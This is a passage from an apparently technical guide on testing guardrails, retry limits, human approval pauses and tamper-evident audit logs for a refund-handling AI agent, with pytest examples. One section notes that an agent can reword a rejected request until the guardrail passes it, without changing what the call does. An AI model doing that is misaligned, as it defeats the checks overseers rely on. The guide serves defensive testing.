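The model's script is a function, so it can keep generating requests until the harness stops it. A list of three scripted requests would end the run by itself, so it wouldn't test the limit. The database fails either twice, after which the third request must succeed, or a thousand times. A thousand works better than "always" because a harness with no limit then finishes after 1,001 requests, and the test fails with a clear message instead of hanging.

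When the harness waits between retries, the fake clock moves its time forward and returns immediately. The test can also advance the clock by an hour to run anything the harness has scheduled for later, such as a retry in a background queue. It can check the waits too, since three attempts should have two between them.

In the test of a guardrail that always refuses, the scripted model requests the $900 refund again after every block. The guardrail must receive exactly the permitted number of requests, the spy must record no call, and the run must end as halted. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a harsher version in which the worker reports success every time and the gate always refuses. That run must also end as halted, not as done.

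Counting requests at the database is safer than counting rows in the harness's log. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' software, a run that reached its limit of ten attempts wrote an eleventh row to record that it had stopped, so anyone counting rows would have concluded that the limit had failed.

Their software also had a time limit but checked it only between attempts, so one loop with a limit of 120 seconds spent more than 300 on a single attempt. To test for this, the stand-in tool doesn't return while the test moves the fake clock past the limit. The test passes only if the harness then ends the run. A short test with a real clock and a real process is still necessary, because a fake clock can't show that the harness can interrupt a hung process.

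After the repair, most of the time limits turned out to be too short. Of the 69 workflows, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, but a real agent took a median of 48 seconds for one. The tests had used a stand-in that finished in 0.4 seconds. Scripted tests can show that the harness enforces a limit, but a team needs live trials to find out whether the limit is realistic.

**A restart in mid-loop.** A counter held only in memory goes back to zero when the process restarts. In this test the process dies while the database is handling the second request:

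```python
@pytest.mark.timeout(10)
def test_restart_does_not_refill_the_budget(tmp_path):
    database = FakeOrderDatabase(failures=1000, kill_process_on=2)

    def new_agent():
        return build_agent(model=ScriptedModel(keeps_asking),
                           order_database=database, clock=FakeClock(),
                           store=tmp_path)

    with pytest.raises(ProcessKilled):
        new_agent().run("Where is my parcel?")
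    run = new_agent().resume()
    assert run.state == "halted"
    assert len(database.requests) == 3
```

If the counter is only in memory, the database receives five requests, two before the crash and three after it. If the harness saves the counter after each attempt, the database receives four, because the crash prevented the harness from saving the second. But an attempt that crashes the process every time would never be counted, so the agent would repeat it forever. Saving the counter before each attempt avoids this, though the harness will occasionally count an attempt that never started.

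The first line sets a time limit with the pytest-timeout plugin because this kind of fault can make a test hang. Bhardwaj and colleagues removed the code that read the number of restarts from the stored log to see whether their tests would catch the fault. The test never finished, instead of failing.

Suppose an agent requests a $40 refund and the payment service pays it, but the reply gets lost. The harness reports a timeout, the agent tries again, and the customer receives $80. A limit of three attempts doesn't prevent this, because the agent made only two.

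The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with the request. If the payment service receives the same key again, it returns the original receipt instead of paying again.

```python
def test_lost_reply_does_not_pay_twice():
    payments = FakePaymentService(lose_first_reply=True)
    agent = build_agent(model=ScriptedModel(asks_until_refunded),
                        payment_service=payments, clock=FakeClock())
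    run = agent.run("My kettle arrived broken.")
    assert run.state == "done"
    assert len(payments.requests) == 2
    assert payments.paid == [("T-17", 40)]
```

The stand-in has to pay again if the key is different, as the real service would. A more forgiving one would hide the fault.

The choice of key matters because the model may also retry. If the harness creates a new key for each tool call, a model that requests the refund again after a timeout will cause a second payment. A key made from the ticket and the amount would block a legitimate refund for a second $40 item on the same ticket. A key made from the ticket and the item avoids both problems, and a passing case with two items checks that both refunds go through. If the payment service doesn't accept keys, the harness has to check whether the payment went through before it retries.

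### How retries weaken a guardrail

A guardrail that sometimes errs gets another chance to err with each retry. Suppose it misses a forbidden call 2% of the time, and its errors are independent. To stop the call over five tries it must block all five, which has a probability of 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The chance that at least one gets through is 9.6%. In general, with a miss rate of α and *m* attempts, it is

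1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

If all 36 calls from the multiplied limits went through the guardrail, the chance of at least one miss would be about 52%. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that miss rates are usually published without the number of attempts, although two systems with the same guardrail and different retry limits can differ greatly in safety.

Retries also help permitted calls get through. If the guardrail wrongly blocks a permitted call 10% of the time, it will block all five of five independent tries only once in 100,000 times. A higher retry limit therefore leads to fewer false blocks but more misses.

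Retries are often not independent. An amount limit in code returns the same result every time, so repeating a $900 request gains nothing. A model that classifies text may also be consistent. If it always misses the same 2% of forbidden requests and catches the rest, the miss rate is still 2% after five identical tries.

An agent that learns from the rejections raises the miss rate. Each rejection message includes the reason, so the agent can reword the request until it passes, without changing what the call does. If the miss rates over five tries were 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, the chance of at least one miss would be 27%. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect such a rise but do not have enough data to measure it. A team can look for it in live trials by recording the miss rate separately for each attempt.

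A second guardrail's errors may not be independent either. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite their earlier work in which two instances of one model worked on each task in turn. In 90% of the tasks where at least one instance failed, both did. This figure may not apply to an agent paired with a guardrail, because both instances were agents.

One protection is to store each block and return it if the agent repeats the call, without consulting the guardrail again. The test scripts a guardrail that returns "block" and then "allow", and a model that makes the same request twice. The spy must record no tool executions. A request with different arguments should still get a new verdict, or the agent could never correct an honest mistake.

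### Feedback, two retries, then a person

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limits how often an agent may correct a rejected call. After feedback such as the name of a missing argument, the agent may revise its plan and retry up to twice. If the third attempt also fails, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human, who receives the whole history and all the feedback.

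The design suits the way agents fail, since repeated calls to the same wrong tool made up 20% to 32% of failures in the benchmark, depending on the model and framework. With Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails fixed 30 of the 151 scenarios that had failed without them and broke 2 of the 429 that had succeeded.

These results concern ordinary mistakes more than forbidden actions, because the guardrails check for missing arguments, skipped tools and redundant calls. Naik and colleagues call the guardrails rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs all three, so their verdicts can vary and their misses can add up over the attempts. If a guardrail independently missed a mistake 2% of the time, a mistake repeated on three attempts would have a 5.9% chance of getting through at least once. The same model also helped write the scenarios and judged the results, and it may have overlooked the same mistakes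 in both roles. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

For the refund agent, a test of this design uses a scripted model that omits the ticket number every time. The guardrail must run exactly three times, the spy must record no call, and a person must receive one alert containing all three pieces of feedback. If the model requests the same call a fourth time, the permanent block must still hold and no second alert should go out. In the passing case, the model supplies the ticket number on its third attempt, and the spy must record one refund and no alert.

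## Human approval pauses

The shop's policy requires a person to approve refunds above $100 and up to $500. When the agent requests a $400 refund, the harness holds the call, asks a reviewer, and runs it only if the reviewer approves. The wait may last two minutes or a weekend. During that time, the process can restart, the policy can change, and the reviewer can click twice.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts the controls on agents into categories and counts runtime approval as the only one that stops the agent so that a person can decide. A block gives the reviewer no way to approve the $900 refund, and a notification after the fact arrives once the money has gone. A notification and an approval request can look identical on the reviewer's screen ("Refund of $400, ticket T-17"), so a test has to check the spy tool for a refund call before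 anybody answers.

### The states of a request

| State | Meaning | Refund calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| requested | the harness has created the request but not yet delivered it | none |
| waiting | a reviewer can answer | none |
| approved | a reviewer said yes in time | one |
| rejected | a reviewer said no | none |
| expired | nobody answered before the deadline | none |
| cancelled | the customer or an operator withdrew the request | none |

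A request moves from "requested" to "waiting" and then to one of the other four states, where it stays. If the harness crashes before delivering the request, no reviewer knows about it, so the harness should deliver it after restarting, under the same identifier. "Approved" means only that the reviewer approved the request, and the payment can still fail.

Systems differ in how much of an agent's work they pause while waiting for human approval. The firewall by Yuan and colleagues can mark a call as "pending" instead of allowing or blocking it, and the agent runs no tools and makes no model calls while a call is pending. OpenAI's kit lets calls that a person has already decided on go ahead while others still wait.

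Approval systems also differ in how long they wait. Yuan and colleagues' firewall stops waiting after five minutes, while LangGraph waits indefinitely. The hosting company Cloudflare offers one kind of approval that can stay open for months or years and another with a configured expiry. Waiting doesn't use up a run's retry budget, so a paused run without a deadline may never end.

### Six properties and their tests

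| Property | What the test does | What the spy must record |
|---|---|---|
| No effect while waiting | pauses on a refund and moves the clock to just before the deadline | nothing |
| No effect after rejection or expiry | rejects the request or lets it expire, then sends a late "approve" | nothing |
| One effect after approval | approves the request twice | one call |
| The approved arguments run | approves $400, then has the model propose $450 | $400 or nothing |
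| One approval releases one call | leaves two refunds pending and approves the second | only the second |
| A waiting run survives a restart | rebuilds the agent from saved data, then approves | one call |

A single test with four sets of values covers the first three rows. The invented helper `answer` sends a decision as the shop's approval page would, then lets the run continue:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("answer, state, calls", [
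    ("approve", "approved", 1),
    ("reject", "rejected", 0),
    ("cancel", "cancelled", 0),
    (None, "expired", 0),
])
def test_only_approval_releases_the_refund(answer, state, calls):
    refund, clock = SpyTool("refund"), FakeClock()
    model = ScriptedModel([
        tool_call("refund", ticket="T-17", amount=400),
        final_text("I have dealt with your request."),
    ])
    agent = build_agent(model=model, tools=[refund], clock=clock,
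                        approval_deadline_hours=48)
    request = agent.run("My mixer arrived broken.").pending[0]

    clock.advance(hours=47)
    assert refund.calls == []             # nothing runs during the wait

    if answer:
        agent.answer(request.id, answer)
    else:
        clock.advance(hours=2)
    assert agent.request_state(request.id) == state
    assert len(refund.calls) == calls

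    agent.answer(request.id, "approve")   # a second click, or a late one
    assert len(refund.calls) == calls
```

The final "approve" is a double click in the first case, which is the passing case, and a late approval in the other three.

The next test covers the last two rows of the table:

```python
def test_one_approval_releases_one_refund_after_restart(tmp_path):
    refund = SpyTool("refund")

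    def new_agent(*replies):
        return build_agent(model=ScriptedModel(list(replies)),
                           tools=[refund], store=tmp_path)

    both = [tool_call("refund", ticket="T-17", amount=300),
            tool_call("refund", ticket="T-18", amount=300)]
    first, second = new_agent(both).run("Refund both, please.").pending

    agent = new_agent(final_text("Done."))    # stands for a new process
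    agent.answer(second.id, "approve")
    assert [call.ticket for call in refund.calls] == ["T-18"]
    assert agent.request_state(first.id) == "waiting"
```

The test approves the second request because a harness that matches answers to requests by order would wrongly pay ticket T-17. Both halves of the test run in one Python process, so data in global variables would survive the simulated restart. A slower version that starts a second process avoids this problem.

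### How OpenAI's kit and Temporal resume a run

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as always needing approval or supply a function that checks the arguments, for example to require approval for amounts above $100. When the model requests a call that needs approval, the harness records it without running it and returns a list of pending approvals with a state object. The application can save this state as text. *Human-in-the-loop*, the guide for the Python SDK, shows a program that writes the state to a file and loads it again, possibly in another process. The program then approves or rejects each item and resumes the same run.

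An approval covers one call, which the kit identifies by its call ID, unless the application sets `always_approve`. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* says that with this option, the same tool stays approved for the rest of the run, even after the application saves and reloads the state. A reviewer who clicks "always" on a $101 refund would therefore also approve a later $500 refund in that run. A test checks that the shop's approval page never sends this option for refunds. It approves one refund through the page's own code and has the model request another, which must pause again.

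Approvals can also be nested. If the support agent calls the orders agent as a tool, that call may need approval, and so may a refund that the orders agent requests. Both appear in the outer run's list, and approving the call must leave the refund waiting. The saved state also includes the application's own context data, so a containment test should search it too.

Temporal is a durable-execution system, which means it stores the history of a program's steps on a server and can rebuild the program's state from that history after a crash. Phillip explains in *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* that a program uses no computing time while it waits for approval. The server also stores the deadline timer, so a restart does not reset it. In the guide's example, a reviewer has 48 hours to respond, then a backup reviewer has another 48, and then the program automatically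 rejects the document. A test of the automatic rejection has to advance the clock by 96 hours.

Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* accepts a decision only if its request ID matches the pending request. The handler in Phillip's example accepts any decision that arrives during a wait, and the decision doesn't identify a version of the document. If an approval of the old version arrives after the author submits a new one, the program approves the new version.

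Deploying new code can also break a waiting run. Temporal replays the program's code against the stored history and raises an error if the code now issues different commands. OpenAI recommends storing a version marker with the saved state so the application can load that state with matching code. A team can test for this breakage by saving a paused run from the current release and resuming it with the next one.

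### Code that runs again in LangGraph

The steps in a LangGraph agent are nodes, and a node pauses by calling `interrupt()`. LangChain's *Interrupts*, the guide from the company behind LangGraph, states that a resumed node restarts from its beginning and not from the line where it paused. The code before the pause therefore runs again:

```python
def refund_node(state):
    send_email(state["customer"], "A colleague is checking your refund.")
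    approved = interrupt({"ticket": "T-17", "amount": 400})
    if approved is True:
        refund(ticket="T-17", amount=400)
    return {"approved": approved}
```

On the first run, the node sends the email and stops at `interrupt()`. When the reviewer answers, LangGraph restarts the node from its first line, so the node sends the email again. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer and the node continues. The customer gets two emails about one refund, and would get three if the node had two pauses.

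The fix is to send the email in an earlier node, which finishes before the pause and does not run again. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer named Setu objected that splitting nodes this way "feels like ceremony" and asked whether a node could detect that it was resuming. Setu had found an internal flag for this, but it is also true when LangGraph retries a failed node, so it can't distinguish a resume from a retry.

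Putting the effect after the pause is not always enough. LangChain's guide has an example tool that pauses and then sends an email, and a node that runs all the tool calls in a reply one after another. If the model requests two emails, the documented rules lead to this sequence:

1. The node starts the first email's tool, which pauses.
2. The reviewer approves. The node restarts, sends the first email, and pauses at the second.
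3. The reviewer approves again. The node restarts, finds the stored answer for the first email, sends that email a second time, and then sends the second.

A test with one email would never reveal this fault, so the test needs two pending email calls in one reply, approval of both, and a check that a spy recorded each email exactly once.

Two other mistakes can let an action run without approval. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, so a general `try/except` around `interrupt()` catches it and the node carries on, even if the next step is a refund. The second mistake is to accept any answer that Python treats as true, as LangChain's example of an approval step does. Any non-empty text counts as true, including "no", and LangGraph validates answers only if the developer supplies a typed schema. The code above therefore compares the answer with `True`, and a test can send "no", "false"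 and an empty reply to check that none of them releases the refund.

### When the request or the policy changes during the wait

Suppose a single LangGraph node calls the model, receives a request for a $400 refund, and pauses for approval. When the run resumes, the node calls the model again, which may now request $450. The reviewer's approval of $400 would then be applied to the $450 refund. A test for this scripts the model to request $400 on the first call and $450 on the second. The test passes if the spy records either a $400 refund or no refund, since a $450 refund needs a new approval request.

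*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends binding each review to the exact action and checking again if its arguments change. The simplest way to do this is to save the arguments with the request and run the action with the saved copy. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) proposes an approval that is valid only for a given person, agent, session, tool, set of arguments, scope and expiry time, but notes that the same arguments can still have a different effect.

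The effect of a tool call can change after a reviewer approves it, even if its arguments stay the same. Suppose a reviewer approves `refund(ticket="T-17", full=True)` when the order comes to $400, and the customer adds a $50 item before the tool runs. The refund is now $450. The harness should calculate the amount before it asks the reviewer and pass that amount to the tool.

Sometimes the reviewer edits the proposed call. In LangChain's email example, the reviewer's answer can replace the recipient, subject and text. A reviewer can use this to correct $400 to $350, but a typo could turn $400 into $4,000, so the guardrail has to check the edited call. For jobs that an outside system approves, LangChain advises treating a changed request as a new job.

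The policy can also change during the wait. Suppose the shop lowers its upper limit from $500 to $300 on Saturday, and on Monday a reviewer approves a $400 refund that has been waiting since Friday. LangChain advises re-reading prices, stock and policy after a long pause, and the shop should run the guardrail again just before the payment. The guardrail will now return "block", which an approval does not override as it would satisfy "ask a human", so the refund must not run. The second check also counts other refunds made on the ticket during the wait. If those total $200, another $400 would exceed even the old limit.

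The second check can easily cause an endless loop. If the policy has not changed, the guardrail returns "ask a human" for the $400 refund again, and the harness has to detect that a human has already answered. The ordinary approval test catches this fault because the spy would record no call.

Resuming a saved run on the old code, as OpenAI recommends, can undermine a new policy. If the limit is a constant in the agent's code, the old version still applies the $500 limit. The limits should therefore be in a store that every version reads. The test pauses a run under the old release, lowers the limit below the refund amount, and approves the refund. The spy must record no refund call. In the passing case, the shop changes only an unrelated email rule, and the refund goes through.

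### Two clicks on "approve"

The sequential test above sends the second click after the harness has handled the first. Real clicks can be a few milliseconds apart and reach two servers. Both servers can then read "waiting", change it to "approved" and issue the refund. To prevent this, the server uses a single database update that sets the request to "approved" only if its state is still "waiting", and issues the refund only if the update changed a row.

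OpenAI's saved state makes it easy to run the same pending refund twice, because it is plain text that two servers can load separately, and neither copy can record that the other has already run. The lock that prevents this has to be in the application's database. To test the lock, the tester holds both servers after they have loaded the request, releases them together, and checks that the spy recorded only one call. The same test with one "approve" and one expiry covers an answer that arrives exactly at the deadline.

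A delayed second click can also approve the wrong request. Suppose the first click approves a refund on T-17, and the agent then pauses for approval of a refund on T-18. If the second click sends only "yes" and the conversation's identifier, LangGraph may treat it as approval for T-18. LangChain recommends matching answers to requests by ID when several branches pause at once, and doing so seems wise for single pauses too.

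### A crash between the payment and the record

The reviewer approves a $400 refund, the payment service pays it, and the harness crashes before it saves the result. After the restart, the harness's saved data contains an approved refund with no result. The data would be the same if the harness had crashed just before the payment.

The harness has only this data, so it must do the same thing in both cases. If it tries again, the customer in the first case gets $800. If it doesn't, the customer in the second case gets nothing. Saving more carefully doesn't help, because the payment happens in one system and the record in another, and a crash can always happen between the two. So the harness can guarantee at most one payment or at least one attempt, but by itself it can't guarantee exactly one payment. It can guarantee exactly one effect when that effect is inside its own database, where one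 transaction can include both the effect and the record.

Overcoming this limit requires support from the payment service. The idempotency key that prevents a double payment after a lost reply also makes it safe to retry after a crash, as long as the harness saves the key with the request before the first attempt. If the harness created the key when it resumed, the key would be different after every restart.

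```python
def test_crash_after_payment_pays_once(tmp_path):
    payments = FakePaymentService(kill_process_after_payment=1)

    def new_agent():
        return build_agent(model=ScriptedModel(asks_for_400_until_refunded),
                           payment_service=payments, store=tmp_path)

    request = new_agent().run("My mixer arrived broken.").pending[0]
    with pytest.raises(ProcessKilled):
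        new_agent().answer(request.id, "approve")
    new_agent().resume()
    assert payments.paid == [("T-17", 400)]
    assert [r.key for r in payments.requests] == [request.key] * 2
```

Even with durable execution, a step can run twice. Phillip warns that Temporal may rerun a step if a worker process crashes partway through it, and recommends using idempotency keys or checking the outside system before acting. Checking first is less reliable than using a key, because if the original payment request is still in transit, the harness will find no payment and send another request. But a service may discard old keys, so after a long outage the harness should check the payment records before retrying.

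If the receiving system doesn't accept keys, the team has to choose between risking a duplicate action and risking a missed one. A second "your refund is under review" email does little harm, so the harness can resend it if it can't confirm that the first one was sent. When it's unclear whether a refund went through, the case should go to a person who can look it up.

### Whether the reviewer reads the request

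These tests supply the reviewer's answer, so they show that a "no" stops the refund, but not that a real reviewer would reject a bad one. A test can check only that the reviewer has the information to spot a bad refund, by asserting that the approval page contains the exact amount, the ticket and the rule that caused the pause.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The largest measurement is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The share who did so was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

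The company was arguing for its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, so they had less to lose than on their own projects. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests.

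Smaller studies found that reviewers were more attentive but still unreliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Approval rates ranged from 20.6% for a public post about the user's travels to 88.2% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, because a traveller might want the agent to make that call.

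Fewer prompts did not make people stricter in Yan's study. Another 35 participants first set rules for four kinds of action, mostly choosing "ask me". They then received 10.9 prompts on average and, of the actions they were asked about that went beyond the task, approved 66.8%. The comparison is imperfect because they were asked only about kinds of action they had not already allowed or forbidden.

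What the prompt contains seems to matter more. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats:

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
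| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Giving reviewers more information helps a lot. Whether arranging that information helps further is uncertain, since the adjusted difference of 7.9 points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two formats.

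None of these reviewers approved refunds for a living, so the shop can't take its own rate from these studies. Anthropic's test, which had one bad request among many harmless ones, was closest to the shop's conditions, and its reviewers did worst. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those the user had switched prompts off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

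The shop's own logs won't settle the question either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The shop can measure attention directly by occasionally adding a request that any careful reviewer would reject, such as a $400 refund on a $40 kettle, with a spy tool in place of the payment service. It can then track the share of these requests that reviewers reject over time, as it would track the miss rate of a model-based guardrail.

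## Audit events

An audit event is a stored record of one decision by a guardrail or a person, and of what followed from it. If a customer complains in March about a refund that the shop refused in December, the audit event shows which rule led to the refusal, which version of the rule was in force, and whether any money moved.

Most teams already keep debug logs and performance traces, but neither is a good substitute for audit events. Debug logs help developers find faults, and performance traces show how long each step of a run took.

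| | Debug log | Performance trace | Audit event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | finding a fault in the code | finding slow or failed steps | establishing who or what decided, and the result |
| Can the team drop some entries? | yes | yes, many teams keep only a sample | no |
| When the harness writes it | at any time | often after the step ends | before it acts on the decision |
| Format | free text | timed steps, called spans | fixed fields |

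Traces come closest to audit events, since many include guardrail verdicts, but they can be misleading. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* explains that the default engine of NeMo Guardrails, a guardrail library, builds its spans only after a request completes. If the process crashed just after paying a refund, the trace might be missing. In Microsoft's tracing software, a guardrail's span should sit inside the span of the operation it protects, such as `execute_tool`. A blocked refund can therefore appear under `execute_tool` even though no tool ran, and a test that counts `execute_tool` spans would count it as a payment.

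### A record of the blocked $900 refund

```json
{
  "seq": 412,
  "kind": "decision",
  "run": "run-88",
  "call": "call-1",
  "tool": "refund",
  "rule": "refund-limit",
  "rule_version": "7",
  "verdict": "block",
  "reason": "above_upper_limit",
  "decided_by": "guardrail",
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:15:02Z",
  "arguments_digest": "hmac-sha256:9f2c...",
  "previous_digest": "sha256:41ab..."
}
```

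The harness writes this record before it acts on the verdict. If the tool runs, it adds a second record with the same `call` and the kind `result`. If the harness crashes between the two, the log contains an "allow" without a result.

The rule's version matters because rules change. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describe a gate that sorts an agent's shell commands into 33 classes. They report three faults that changed the class of some commands between releases. An auditor who reran an old decision with the current rule might get a different verdict. Without the version, the auditor couldn't tell whether the rule had changed or somebody had altered the record. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* has fields for a policy's ID, name, version and decision, but all four are optional, so a test should check that the harness fills them in.

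An audit event should record the reason as a fixed code. Taneja and Weber's gate returned only a sentence meant for people, so their measurement scripts had to extract the class from its wording. They point out that rewording the message would silently change the classification.

The field `decided_by` can also contain a reviewer's ID or the word "timeout". If the guardrail is unavailable and the harness fails closed, the record should show this, or an outage will look like a surge in forbidden refunds.

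A digest is a short fingerprint of data. It lets the shop check later that the refund a reviewer approved is the one that ran, without keeping the customer's details in the log. But an ordinary digest does not hide a value that is easy to guess. There are only 100,000 amounts from one cent to $1,000, and anybody who knows the ticket number can compute each one's digest and look for a match. The example therefore uses HMAC, a digest that also depends on a secret key. The harness must first write the arguments in one standard form, because `900` and `900.00` have different digests. The shop may prefer to store the amount in plain form, since investigators will need it and it is hardly sensitive.

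### Testing the log against the spy

| Property | A fault that breaks it | How a test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision has one event | the harness repeats a log write and stores the event twice | it compares the stored decisions with the expected ones |
| Each effect has an earlier "allow" or approval | a background task writes the record after the tool has started | the spy reads the stored log at the moment of the call |
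| Each block has no effect after it | the harness records the verdict but ignores it | it looks for a spy call or a result with the blocked call's ID |
| The order survives parallel calls | two records have the same timestamp | it freezes the clock and checks the sequence numbers |
| Secrets are absent | the reason quotes a customer's address | it searches the stored log for a marker |

One test with two refunds covers the first three rows. The helper names are again invented:

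```python
def decisions(log):
    return sorted((r.call, r.verdict)
                  for r in log.read() if r.kind == "decision")

def test_log_agrees_with_the_spy(tmp_path):
    log = AuditLog(tmp_path)
    log_at_call = []
    refund = SpyTool("refund",
                     on_call=lambda call: log_at_call.append(decisions(log)))
    model = ScriptedModel([
        [tool_call("refund", id="a", ticket="T-17", amount=40),
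         tool_call("refund", id="b", ticket="T-18", amount=900)],
        final_text("I refunded one of the two orders."),
    ])
    agent = build_agent(model=model, tools=[refund], audit_log=log)
    agent.run("Please refund both orders.")

    assert decisions(log) == [("a", "allow"), ("b", "block")]
    assert [call.id for call in refund.calls] == ["a"]
    assert ("a", "allow") in log_at_call[0]
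    assert [r.call for r in log.read() if r.kind == "result"] == ["a"]
```

The spy copies the stored decisions as soon as the refund tool starts. If the "allow" is missing from that copy, the harness called the tool before it stored the decision. Comparing timestamps would be less reliable, because the harness could give a late record an early timestamp. `log.read()` has to read from the disk or database, not from the harness's memory.

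The number of audit events depends on the number of decisions, and one call can involve several. A $300 refund involves three: the guardrail returns "ask a human", a named reviewer approves the refund, and a final check runs just before payment. If the harness stores a block and returns it when the agent repeats the call, the team has to decide whether returning the stored block counts as another decision. Recording it seems better, because otherwise the log wouldn't show how often the agent tried.

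Timestamps can fail to show the order of audit events, because parallel calls can have equal timestamps and two servers' clocks can differ. It is safer for the log store to number the records as it receives them. To test this, the tester freezes the clock, starts two refunds together and makes them finish in reverse order. Each call's decision must still come before its result, and the numbers must have no gaps or repeats.

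The search for secrets uses the marker method from the tests of blocked content, with the marker in the arguments of an email call. It should cover both permitted and blocked calls. The tester can also run the same call under two different keys and check that the digests differ, to catch a harness that uses an unkeyed digest by mistake.

These comparisons work for almost any scripted run, so a team can apply them automatically after every test that uses a spy tool.

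### When the log store is down

If the harness can't write an event, it can stop the agent or save the event in a local buffer and carry on. Stopping guarantees that no refund runs without a record, but the agent then goes down whenever the log does. At the shop's 10,000 tool calls a day, a ten-minute outage would stop about 70 calls. A buffer keeps the agent working, but it can fill up, and the buffered events are lost if the machine fails before sending them.

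The shop can choose separately for each tool, and would probably stop refunds and buffer order lookups. A block must hold whether or not the harness can record it, so it needs no such choice.

The harness writes to the log twice for each refund, and a failure means something different each time:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("fails, refunds", [
    (lambda write: True, 0),          # the store is down throughout
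    (lambda write: write == 2, 1),    # only the second write fails
])
def test_refund_when_the_log_fails(fails, refunds):
    refund = SpyTool("refund")
    store = FakeAuditStore(fails=fails)
    agent = build_agent(model=ScriptedModel(asks_until_refunded),
                        tools=[refund], audit_store=store)
    agent.run("My kettle arrived broken.")
    assert store.attempted_writes > 0
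    assert len(refund.calls) == refunds
```

If the decision on a refund can't be stored, the refund must not run. If the audit write fails after the refund has been paid, the harness has to keep the result and repeat only the write. Reporting a failed refund to the model risks a second payment, just as it does when a reply is lost.

A buffer for audit events needs its own test, in which the agent looks up an order while the store is down and the process then dies. After the process restarts and the store recovers, the log must contain each event exactly once and in the original order. The agent must stop when the buffer is full.

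### Detecting altered records with a hash chain

Someone with access to the log could change a record after it is written. A hash chain makes such changes detectable because each record includes the digest of the previous one.

A toy digest function multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the refund amount, and keeps the last three digits. Real chains use a function such as SHA-256, which covers the whole record and is designed so that nobody can find a different record with the same digest.

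| Record | Refund | Previous digest, stored in the record | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 000 | 7 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 040 |
| 2 | $400 | 040 | 7 × 40 + 400 = 680 | 680 |
| 3 | $100 | 680 | 7 × 680 + 100 = 4,860 | 860 |

Suppose an employee changes the second refund from $400 to $40. The digest of record 2 is now 7 × 40 + 40 = 320, but record 3 still contains 680, so the check fails there. The employee can make the check pass by putting 320 into record 3, but this changes the digest of record 3 from 860 to 340. In a longer chain, the employee would have to rewrite every later record, and the newest digest would still be different.

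Deleting the last record is easier. Records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain that ends in 680, and nothing in them shows that a third record existed. Only someone who kept the newest digest, 860, somewhere else can tell that a record is missing.

```python
def verify(records, newest):
    previous = START
    for record in records:
        if record["previous_digest"] != previous:
            return False
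        previous = digest(record)
    return previous == newest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("damage", [
    lambda records: records[1].update(amount=40),   # alter the second
    lambda records: records.pop(1),                 # delete the second
    lambda records: records.reverse(),              # change the order
    lambda records: records.pop(),                  # delete the last
])
def test_damage_is_noticed(damage):
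    records = three_records()
    newest = digest(records[-1])
    assert verify(records, newest)
    damage(records)
    assert not verify(records, newest)
```

Without the last line of `verify`, the final case would fail. The copy of the newest digest has to be stored somewhere that the people and programs that can write to the log can't change it, such as another company's storage. If the shop copies the digest once an hour, someone could still remove the records written since the last copy, up to about 400 at 10,000 decisions a day.

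Signatures make records harder to rewrite. Taneja and Weber sign each record using HMAC and a key that the operator holds. Yuan and colleagues use Ed25519, whose signatures outsiders can check but not forge. An employee without the key could not have repaired record 3. But signing each record does not reveal that the last record is missing, because the remaining signatures are all valid.

Parallel calls can also break a chain that nobody has tampered with. If two servers both read 680 as the newest digest and each adds a record after it, the chain has two branches and verification fails. The store must read the newest digest and add the record in one atomic step. A test can check this by adding fifty records in parallel and then running `verify`.

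He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, put more into each record. At step *t* it is

*Cₜ* = ⟨*iₜ*, *Jₜ*, *Eₜ*, *aₜ*, H(*cₜ*), H(*Cₜ*₋₁)⟩

where *i* is the action the model proposes, *J* its stated justification, *E* the verdict, *a* the action the system executed, *c* the information used for the verdict, and H a digest. This keeps the whole story in one place. However, if the harness waits for the action to finish before it writes the record, a crash in between also loses the decision.

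### A record is only a claim

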